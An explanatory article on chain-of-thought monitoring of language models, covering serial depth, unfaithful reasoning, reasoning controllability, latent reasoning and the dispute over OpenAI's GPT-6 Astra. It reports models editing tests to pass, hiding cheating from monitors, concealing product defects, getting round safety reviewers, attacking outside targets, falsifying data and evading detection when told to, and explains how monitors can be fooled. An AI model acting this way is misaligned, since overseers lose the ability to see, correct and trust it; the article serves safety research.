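Most language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel but needs the results of the layer before, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in sequence. If a problem takes more steps than that, the model can't solve it in a single pass, but it can write down an intermediate result and read it on the next pass.

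Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, using a task that resembles following shuffled cups. The model must work out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five items. If the items start as A B C D E, swapping the first two gives B A C D E, and then moving the last item to the front gives E B A C D. Writing down the order after each rearrangement reduces the task to one easy step at a time. Theorists widely believe that no method can combine a long series of rearrangements in a small, fixed number of steps.

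Small transformers that had to answer at once usually scored about 20 per cent, the same as guessing among five items. Transformers that wrote down each intermediate order learned the task well. They had also received more information during training, so to test whether that explained the difference, the researchers gave other models the same intermediate orders as extra training targets but didn't let them write the orders down and read them back. Those models did not learn the task well, so the benefit came from the writing itself.

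Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T intermediate tokens can do any calculation that a circuit of T simple logic gates can. In the proof, the model writes the output of one gate at each step. To work out "A and not B", for example, it writes the value of "not B", then looks back at that value and at A to write the answer. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the number of steps has to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the input to add much power.

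Three researchers at Google DeepMind measured how much a model can do between one written token and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest chain of simple operations, such as one multiplication or one addition, that have to happen in order. Take a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output:

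- The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a threshold function, which takes 2 steps.
- The second layer multiplies (1 step), adds four numbers in pairs (2 steps) and applies the threshold function (1 step), which takes 4 steps.
- The output multiplies (1 step) and adds four numbers (2 steps), which takes 3 steps.

The total is 9. For Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights, the researchers calculated an upper limit that depends on the number of tokens in the text, T:

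depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

At the longest text the model accepts, the limit is 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of the text it reads adds only 20 steps, but each token it writes allows up to about 11,662 more. Each of these steps is a single arithmetic operation, and one step of reasoning may take a great many of them.

In practice, models seem to manage few steps of reasoning without writing them down. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained only to predict text, which had to follow one link and then find a birth year. Most scored close to the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. The largest transformers, with 8 billion weights, reached about 50 per cent, but adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. Much larger models may do better.

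If the written steps help a model work out its answer, the model should not have that answer before it starts writing. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) suggests that it usually doesn't on maths and logic problems. Probes could detect the final answer in a model's activations only towards the end of the reasoning.

### Catching a model that cheats on its tests

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. They usually don't score the reasoning itself, so it can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as a plan to cheat. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), about forty researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes call this a unique opportunity for AI safety.

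Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, is fairly common in training. Suppose a model is rewarded if it repairs a name-sorting program so that it passes its tests. The model can repair the program, or it can edit the tests so they always pass. Someone who sees only the edited files has to work out whether the change to the tests was legitimate. The model's written reasoning can make this obvious. Korbak and colleagues report that models that exploit flaws in how they are rewarded often write phrases like "Let's hack".

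In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a model's written reasoning to catch it cheating on coding tasks. A second language model, the monitor, read the first model's work and flagged signs of cheating. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the monitor detected cheating more effectively when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the first model's actions and outputs.

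OpenAI then tested the approach more widely in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour that people care about. The company built 13 evaluations of three types. In the first, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In the second, experts list the possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the third, the monitor has to predict something the researchers can measure independently, such as whether the model cheated.

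In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the reasoning than with actions and outputs alone, and they did better when the model reasoned for longer. The main exception was a test of whether a model was flattering the user, where monitorability was very low. The researchers also asked the model questions afterwards, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped mainly when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the question, and less when it saw only the answer.

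Reading a model's reasoning can help engineers locate a fault as well as detect it. Korbak and colleagues describe a model that writes, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to." A bank record would show only the transfer, but the reasoning shows that the model obeyed text on a web page, so an engineer knows to work on how it handles such text. Developers also read the reasoning to find broken tools and faulty tests, which can make a good model look bad. The reasoning describes the cause of a fault in words but doesn't identify the weights responsible, so the engineer still has to find a repair.

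Penalising a model for suspect thoughts is a poor fix, because the model can learn to leave them out of its reasoning and keep the behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done something like this by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, they trained recent models with graders that could see the reasoning when awarding rewards. OpenAI analysed its own case and concluded that the mistake had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed.

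### Whether the text describes what produced the answer

A model can write sensible reasoning that leaves out what decided its answer, much as an earlier model misdescribed how it had added two numbers. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in 2025. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, they gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but their written reasoning frequently didn't mention the hints.

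Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question, then switches to A when the question comes with a note that a professor chose A. If its written reasoning argues for A from chemistry and never mentions the professor, a reader would misunderstand why it chose A. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes a study like this by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who compared similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. That feature affected the models' answers, but the models didn't mention it.

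*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts with no planted hints, though in a relatively low percentage of responses.

These findings undermine the common practice of treating the text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) surveyed research papers and found that about a quarter treated the chain of thought as a way to make a model interpretable. The share was higher in medicine, at 16 of 42 papers. A doctor who checks the written reasoning behind a model's diagnosis may be checking an argument that had little influence on that diagnosis.

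The findings are less damaging to monitoring. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, replied to them in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It accepts that readers can't take everything in the reasoning at face value, but its experiments suggest that the text might still contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR sees the reasoning less as the model's account of itself than as a scratchpad for problems that require memory or planning, and a scratchpad can be informative even if it is incomplete.

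The hint experiments fit this view. Copying an answer from a hint takes very few steps, so the model doesn't need to write anything about it. The model would probably need to write notes to carry out a long plan to break into a computer system. The experiments therefore show that a model can leave a simple influence out of its written reasoning, but they are much weaker evidence that it could leave out a complicated plan.

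It is also hard to measure how often a monitor detects a hint's influence, because nobody can tell exactly which answers the hint caused. Suppose a model chooses answer A in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 50 of 100 with one. The hint must have caused at least 30 of those 50 answers, but the model might have chosen A anyway in the other 20. Suppose the monitor reports the hint's influence in 24 of the 50. If all 24 are among the 30 that the hint caused, the monitor caught 80 per cent of them. If 20 of the 24 are among the other answers, it caught only 4 of the 30, or 13 per cent.

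Fu and colleagues proved that these two extremes are the limits in general. If p₀ and p₁ are the rates of the target answer without and with the hint, and d is the share of target answers for which the monitor reports an influence, then:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

(d + R − 1) / R ≤ share of caused answers detected ≤ d / R

A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. In the example, R is 0.6 and d is 0.48. OpenAI's researchers introduced the standard score for such tests. It uses the upper limit, so it can make a monitor look much better than it is. The OpenAI team published equivalent limits in October 2026.

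### When written reasoning is good evidence of safety

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reveal a harmful plan in its written reasoning. The plan may take more successive steps than the model can do in its layers, so it has to write some of them down, or the model may tend to reason in writing even when it doesn't have to. They think only the first reason could make it possible to detect the worst behaviour reliably. The tendency could disappear, and when a task is easy enough to do without written reasoning, harmless-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that the model has no harmful plan.

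Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to do a hard task, harmless-looking text is good evidence of safety only under three conditions. First, the harmful act has to require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for sabotage or for a model copying itself to outside computers, but not for every dangerous action. Second, the words need to have their ordinary meanings. A model could in principle use innocent words as a private code, but models learn to write from human text and so far mostly use words as people do. Third, the incriminating part of the reasoning has to be in the text, and a model might instead write down only the harmless part of a plan and work out the rest in its layers.

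Korbak and colleagues warn that these conditions may not last. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's text readable, and more of it could make the text drift from ordinary English. There are early signs of this. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, though it is unclear how much this hampers monitoring. The forum review *open weight training practices and implications for cot* mentions illegible passages in GPT-5's reasoning. However, OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its largest training runs of this type and found that it rose early and then changed little.

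New model designs could also let a model do more of its reasoning in vectors, so that it no longer needs to write the reasoning out. Training pressure on the final answer may also affect the written reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) consistently found lower monitorability on harder tasks, although the argument about necessity might seem to predict the opposite, since the model has to write more. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning helps. On a given problem, more text gives the monitor more to read, but a harder problem may also involve more thinking that never reaches the text. Developers therefore can't assume monitoring will work best on the most difficult and dangerous tasks.

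In their position paper, Korbak and colleagues recommend that companies measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding which models to release. For example, if a model's reasoning becomes less readable late in training, the company might release an earlier version. But they think a company could reasonably accept a model that is slightly harder to monitor if correcting its reasoning made it much safer.

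### Whether models can disguise their reasoning

A model that detects someone is reading its reasoning might deliberately write something misleading. To do so, it would need to control what it writes there. OpenAI tested this ability, called chain-of-thought controllability, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026.

The researchers took over 13,000 tasks from existing tests of science, coding and other subjects, and added to each an instruction about how the model should write its reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters, avoiding certain words or ending every sentence with a particular word. Compliance rates for the 13 reasoning models ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent. The models generally understood the instruction, and often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued to do so.

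Larger models controlled their reasoning somewhat better, though the effect levelled off. Control got worse when models reasoned for longer. In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, it also fell by more than a factor of ten during training on maths problems. Telling models that someone was monitoring them improved their control slightly. An automated search found prompts that improved it further, but those gains mostly did not carry over to new kinds of instruction.

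These results are reassuring about current models, but only indirectly. A model might be better at leaving a plan out of its reasoning than at writing its reasoning in lower-case letters. The researchers accept that their tests could overestimate or underestimate the control that matters. They also don't know why models have so little control, so they can't say whether this will last. METR (2026) likewise finds that current models are very poor at following simple instructions about their reasoning, but thinks future models could improve. It has begun training open models to follow such instructions, to find out how easily they could improve.

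### What readable reasoning costs

Training a model to reason more readably can slightly reduce its performance. When DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language, the reasoning became easier to follow but the model performed slightly worse, apparently because mixing languages had helped somewhat.

A company can also choose a model that has to write out more of its reasoning. A larger model does more calculation for every token, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. OpenAI's 2025 study compared models of different sizes. The computing power used for their initial training varied about a hundredfold, but they all received the same further training on maths, science and coding. The researchers varied how long each model reasoned, then compared the monitorability of models that scored equally well.

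OpenAI researchers found that a smaller model with long reasoning could nearly match the performance of a larger one with brief reasoning and be much easier to monitor. They call the slight loss in performance and the extra computation per answer a "monitorability tax."

The amount of extra computation depends on how much smaller the model is and how much more it writes. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so a model with a tenth as many weights that writes 20 times as many tokens does about twice as much computation. Users may also wait longer for an answer, and OpenAI did not take that delay into account. The amount of extra computation is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern well.

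Companies pay for every token a model writes, so they have a reason to train it to write fewer. This can remove reasoning steps that a monitor needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning. Another language model then rated each text from 0 to 4 on whether it included all the necessary steps and whether a person could follow it. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell slightly, from 3.794 to 3.480, after only 200 steps of training.

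### Training models to be easier to monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to reverse such losses by training a model to write reasoning that carries as much information as possible about what it will do next. They chose this over rewarding the model whenever a monitor correctly predicted its behaviour, because that reward might teach the model to satisfy that one monitor. They also wanted the reasoning to reveal problems nobody had thought to look for.

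For each question x, the model writes several pairs of reasoning z and output o. The training program then calculates how likely each output is after its own reasoning and after the reasoning from the other attempts:

reward = (1 / length of o) × [ln P(o | x, z) − ln(average of P(o | x, z′) over all the attempts)]

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question, and one of them ends in the answer B, which is a single token. If B has a probability of 0.9 after that attempt's reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three, the average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.9 / 0.3), about 1.1. If B has a probability of 0.9 after all four, the reward is zero, because that attempt's reasoning makes B no more likely than the others' reasoning does.

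Reasoning can carry information that no monitor can use. In the earlier paper *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar and colleagues proved that shared information between reasoning and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. For example, a model could get a high reward by starting its reasoning with "Well" whenever it is about to cheat. To discourage such codes, the new method penalizes changes in the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning. It also concentrates on the least informative texts, so the model can't raise its average just by improving texts that are already clear.

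On the shortened model, this training recovered 56.3 per cent of the lost monitorability on the science questions and kept 80.2 per cent of the reduction in length. It worked less well on competition maths, where it recovered 23.6 per cent of the lost monitorability and kept 72.5 per cent of the reduction.

The researchers then tried a harder case, a small model they had trained to pass the visible tests on programming tasks while hiding its cheating from a monitor. They checked the model's programs with additional tests that it couldn't see, so they knew which programs really worked.

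| Model | Programs that cheated | Programs that worked | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to hide its cheating | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Retrained for informative reasoning, without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Retrained for informative reasoning, with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The version without the penalty cheated least, but over two-thirds of its programs neither cheated nor worked, and the monitor wrongly flagged a fifth of the programs that did not cheat. The version with the penalty is more useful. In 1,000 programs, it would cheat undetected about 167 times, compared with about 851 for the original model. Most of that improvement came from less cheating rather than better detection, and the monitor still missed over 60 per cent of the remaining cheating.

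The method changed the model's behaviour as well as its explanation of that behaviour. Anwar and colleagues traced most of the gain in working programs to new reasoning, which led the model to write correct code it was already capable of writing. The repair was partial and did not require knowing which weights were at fault.

In a third test, a customer-service model had learned from invented documents to hide product defects and to keep its reasoning from revealing this. After retraining, it denied defects in 24.5 per cent of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6 per cent. The monitor caught 93.1 per cent of the remaining denials, up from 39.5 per cent.

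The method also helped with models that the researchers had not made harder to monitor. On a test of harmful requests, one monitor's accuracy at predicting whether a response would be safe rose from 60.5 to 70.2 per cent, where guessing would score 50. But the reasoning often got longer, going from an average of about 33 sentences to 61 on a set of ethical questions. The company has to pay for the extra text, which is another form of the monitorability tax.

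Fu and colleagues took a more direct approach by training models to describe how an added hint, fact or pressure had affected their answers. In one version, a copy of the model received private guidance to write such descriptions, and the original learned to write similar ones without it. Their methods generally improved monitorability, but not always by both measures. On logic problems with a suggested answer, one model's score rose by 12.45 points using the upper limit on detection but fell by 6.22 using the lower limit, so a company that looked only at the first score would have seen a clear success.

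Anwar and colleagues deliberately created the faults used in their recovery tests, so they knew what the monitor should find. They have not yet shown that the method works on faults that arise on their own in more capable models, or that the gains persist after further training.

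## Reasoning in vectors instead of words: the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Language models write out their reasoning on hard problems because one pass through their layers can do only a limited amount of computation. But each token they write can carry only a little information. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, represents each position in a text with 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits if a computer stores each one in 16 bits. Only the token it writes goes back to the first layer for the next pass. The model picks that token from a list of 50,257, so the token carries at most log₂ 50,257, or about 16, bits of information.

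Some researchers have therefore tried letting models carry their intermediate steps in vectors, a method they call latent reasoning or, informally, "neuralese". Nobody can read a vector as they would a sentence. In September 2026, a news report that OpenAI had moved toward latent reasoning with its model GPT-6 Astra started a dispute about how much readable reasoning AI companies may give up.

### Two ways to reason without writing

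Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced a method called Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). An ordinary model uses its last internal vector to score every token, picks a token, and uses that token's vector as the next input. A Coconut model skips these steps and uses the last internal vector as the next input. It does this a fixed number of times, then writes its answer. The researchers first train the model on written solutions, then replace the written steps with vectors, one at a time, until all of them are replaced.

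A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. Suppose a small network has four layers and runs the middle two three times:

depth = 1 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 8

The network runs eight layers of calculation in sequence using the weights of only four. If it ran the loop ten times, its depth would be 22 with the same weights. It produces nothing readable between rounds.

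The looped network is easier to monitor because it still writes a token after every eight layers and can write a chain of thought in the usual way. A four-layer Coconut model that takes six internal steps adds 24 layers of calculation before it writes anything. Astra writes a chain of thought as well as looping, although *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) describes the final answer as a looped model's only output in natural language. That description would be true of a model that looped instead of writing out its reasoning.

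### Where latent reasoning wins and where it loses

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2 Small with three sets of problems. One was school arithmetic in words. The other two, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, ask whether something belongs to a category, given rules such as "every cat is a mammal". ProsQA generally has more rules that lead nowhere. The accuracy figures below are the ones they published. The token counts, which include internal steps, come from a replication by Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*

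| Problems | Correct, answering at once | Correct, written reasoning | Correct, Coconut | Tokens, written reasoning | Tokens, Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% | 31.0 | 9.2 |
| PrOntoQA | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 92.7 | 9.0 |
| ProsQA | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% | 51.6 | 15.5 |

Coconut scored 19.5 points higher than written reasoning on ProsQA and 8.8 points lower on arithmetic. It used 70 to 90 per cent fewer tokens on all three test sets.

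Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut did well on ProsQA because a vector can represent several possibilities at once. Writing "every cat is a mammal" commits a model to one route through the rules, while a vector might put 60 per cent of its weight on that route and 40 per cent on another. When the researchers converted the internal vectors into probabilities for the categories, they thought the pattern looked like a search along several routes in parallel.

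A later method, CODI, trains a model that writes out its reasoning alongside one that doesn't, and pushes their internal vectors to match at a key point. It nearly closed the gap with written reasoning on arithmetic. With GPT-2 Small it scored 43.7 per cent, slightly above written reasoning, but with the larger Llama-3.2-1B it scored 55.6 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for written reasoning.

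Research on looped models has tended towards using only a few loops. Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), has 3.5 billion weights. It averaged 32 loops in training and could run 64 afterwards. Ouro, a later model, uses four loops, and Loopie, a model from July 2026 with 20 billion weights, uses two. Saunshi and colleagues found in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of depth. If so, going from two loops to four helps about as much as going from six to twelve, which takes three times as much extra calculation.

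Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Looping itself saves memory but not computation, since running two layers three times takes as many calculations as running six separate layers once. The savings in computing power come from needing a smaller model for the same performance, and may not carry over to the largest models.

### Whether the vectors are unreadable

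Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested how opaque latent reasoning is. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and Llama-3.2-1B (about a billion). Each model took six internal steps.

The researchers first cut the reasoning short, making the models answer after zero to five steps. On PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the latent models almost always gave the same answer with no internal steps as with all of them. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47 to 98 per cent of their reasoning before their answers settled. The latent models may still do some kind of search, but they don't need the internal steps for it.

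Dilgren and Wiegreffe then asked why Coconut had done so well on ProsQA. The latent models had learned from worked solutions, but the models that answered at once had not. They therefore trained new models on the same data, each able to answer at once, reason in writing or reason in vectors. On the category problems, the scores for answering at once and latent reasoning now differed by no more than 0.4 points. On arithmetic, written reasoning beat latent reasoning by 3.5 to 29.3 points, and latent reasoning beat answering at once by at most 5.9 points.

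The original latent models did need their internal steps for arithmetic, so the researchers tried to read them. They compared each internal vector with the vector for every token in the model's vocabulary and listed the ten closest matches. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. She spends 10 × 3 = 30 minutes on crosswords and 5 × 8 = 40 minutes on sudokus, for a total of 30 + 40 = 70. In the Coconut version of GPT-2 Small, the closest matches at three of the positions were 30, 40 and 70, in that order.

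A program searched the lists for complete solutions. In this model, it found one for 65 per cent of the problems the model got right, or 93 per cent if it could also use numbers from the question. In the other three models, it found one for 8 to 17 per cent without numbers from the question and 65 to 71 per cent with them. Solutions taken at random from other problems appeared in the lists only 2 to 8 per cent of the time, so the length of the lists alone does not explain the matches.

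This search works only for someone who already knows the solution. For cases where the solution isn't known, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a program to propose which calculation a vector stood for, then tested the proposal by changing the question. If a vector that reads 30 stands for 10 × 3, changing the 3 in the question to 6 should make it read 60. They made three such changes for each step, on 460 problems. For the Coconut version of GPT-2 Small, they confirmed a full chain of steps behind 93 per cent of the correct answers when they required at least one of the three changes to work at each step, and 67 per cent when they required all three.

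The rate was up to 62 points lower for wrong answers, so an engineer debugging the model would find its reasoning hardest to read when it had failed. The missing chain could still be a warning sign, because it suggests that the model skipped a step.

These results show that reasoning in vectors can be readable, but they may not apply to a model like Astra. Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, so their vectors may be compressed versions of the words they replaced. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model that learned latent reasoning in its initial training might be much harder to read. Their method also suits arithmetic, where each intermediate result is one number and often one token, but no single token stands for a plan to conceal a mistake. With Coconut, moving from GPT-2 Small to the larger Llama model cut the share of confirmed chains by up to 49 percentage points, although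 with CODI the share changed by no more than 8. Neither Coconut nor CODI uses loops. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also don't claim to have proved that the models use the chains the researchers found.

### What the press reported and what OpenAI confirmed

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, its source was an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023.

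Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to the post. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming the story. In his reply, Pachocki did not give the number of loops or the layers they cover, but he promised to share more about the architecture later.

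OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth either, so outsiders can't turn Pachocki's ratio into a number of layers. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra would run at most 200 before each token, but up to 200,000 in sequence over a 1,000-token chain of thought. Any long chain of reasoning would therefore still have to pass through words. A 100-layer model that loops twice would also have the same depth as an ordinary 200-layer model, which would not obviously be easier to monitor.

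Depth limits how many steps a model can take between tokens, but not how much it can do in each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes company tests in which Astra could do far more tasks without writing any reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold, measured by how long the task takes a person. A model can therefore become much better at reasoning without writing while its depth stays within Pachocki's limit.

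### Harder to monitor, but better behaved in tests

In March 2026 OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In September its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor.

On OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations, a monitor that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at length, but it remained in a few tests. In one set of health questions, for example, adding information about a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its written reasoning appeared to justify them independently of that opinion.

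A monitor given only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. The monitor given everything generally did worse.

Astra was also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens.

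| Model | Chains of thought that obeyed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures cover one range of lengths, so they aren't directly comparable with the overall rates from March. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. Recalling a name takes few steps, so this doesn't show that Astra could carry out a long calculation while writing about something unrelated. OpenAI found no evidence that the model can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

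In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that Astra sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors when the company told it to avoid detection, and that its November successor was better at this in some tests.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause the increase in control, and fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalize the chain of thought to any significant extent. Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, the stage in which OpenAI rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also found that control was correlated with how much a model can do without writing. Its statement about architecture covers only control, so looping may still help explain why Astra needs to write less.

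Readable reasoning can even mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of GPT-6 Astra's work. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's report of the test does not give the number of records or explain the difference. The monitor may have accepted plausible excuses, much as the hiring managers in Chen's experiment deferred to a model whose reasoning they had read. Models from the same family may also miss the same problems.

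OpenAI decided to release Astra mainly because it behaved better than Sol in alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits people set. The first four rows of the table are shares of test runs.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
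| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |

In effect, OpenAI is relying less on reading the model's reasoning and more on testing its behaviour, as Shen recommends for opaque systems. The improvement is large, and OpenAI created some of the tests only after Astra had finished training, so the model can't have learned them. But the behavioural evidence still depends partly on the written reasoning, because OpenAI's monitor used the chain of thought to flag misbehaviour in the coding tasks. A model whose chain of thought was less incriminating could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. The planted-target test doesn't have this weakness, because it counts attacks.

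In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags when OpenAI left those cases out. But this correction removes only cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion, so it will become less reliable as models write less.

Outside evaluators reached mixed conclusions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless considered low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often wrote that it might be in a test. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulation. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet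 access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical review, calls the claim that Astra is OpenAI's most aligned model unjustified, and argues that the company seems to play down how much monitorability it has lost.

### Whether a small step sets a precedent

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that the report about recurrent depth, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki's figure addressed the fear that Astra does nearly all its reasoning in vectors, but not Greenblatt's concerns about what might follow. Greenblatt worried that OpenAI may have trained the model to use many loops but set the number low, in which case the company could raise the number under commercial pressure. He also worried that OpenAI may have started a race towards deeper looped models. Buck Shlegeris, also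 of Redwood, shared this second concern.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines.

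The first worry has some support, because Huginn could use twice as many loops after training as it averaged during training. The second depends partly on whether using many loops is worthwhile, and the trend towards two or four suggests that it may not be. But companies have another reason to hide reasoning; Kahn points out that hiding it makes a model harder for competitors to copy by training their own models on its written steps.

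Losing the written reasoning would also make debugging harder. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

Pachocki does not dispute that written reasoning matters. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, and because OpenAI has to supervise many of these, it is harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better initial training makes them much more capable without written reasoning.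 None of these causes requires loops, which fits his claim on X that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. He hopes to make written reasoning more monitorable again and to combine it with methods that examine a model's internal activity.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability. Balesni had also publicly backed a proposal for the industry to avoid neuralese, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

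On 8 October the three published an open letter. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they asked OpenAI to keep its most advanced models monitorable, honor its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety organizations. They denied being the source of The Information's story. Korbak wrote on X that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and that he believed this was why he lost his job. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the only reason the company gave him was how he had communicated with METR, the organization investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* collects accounts from the other two, who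 say they were given different reasons.

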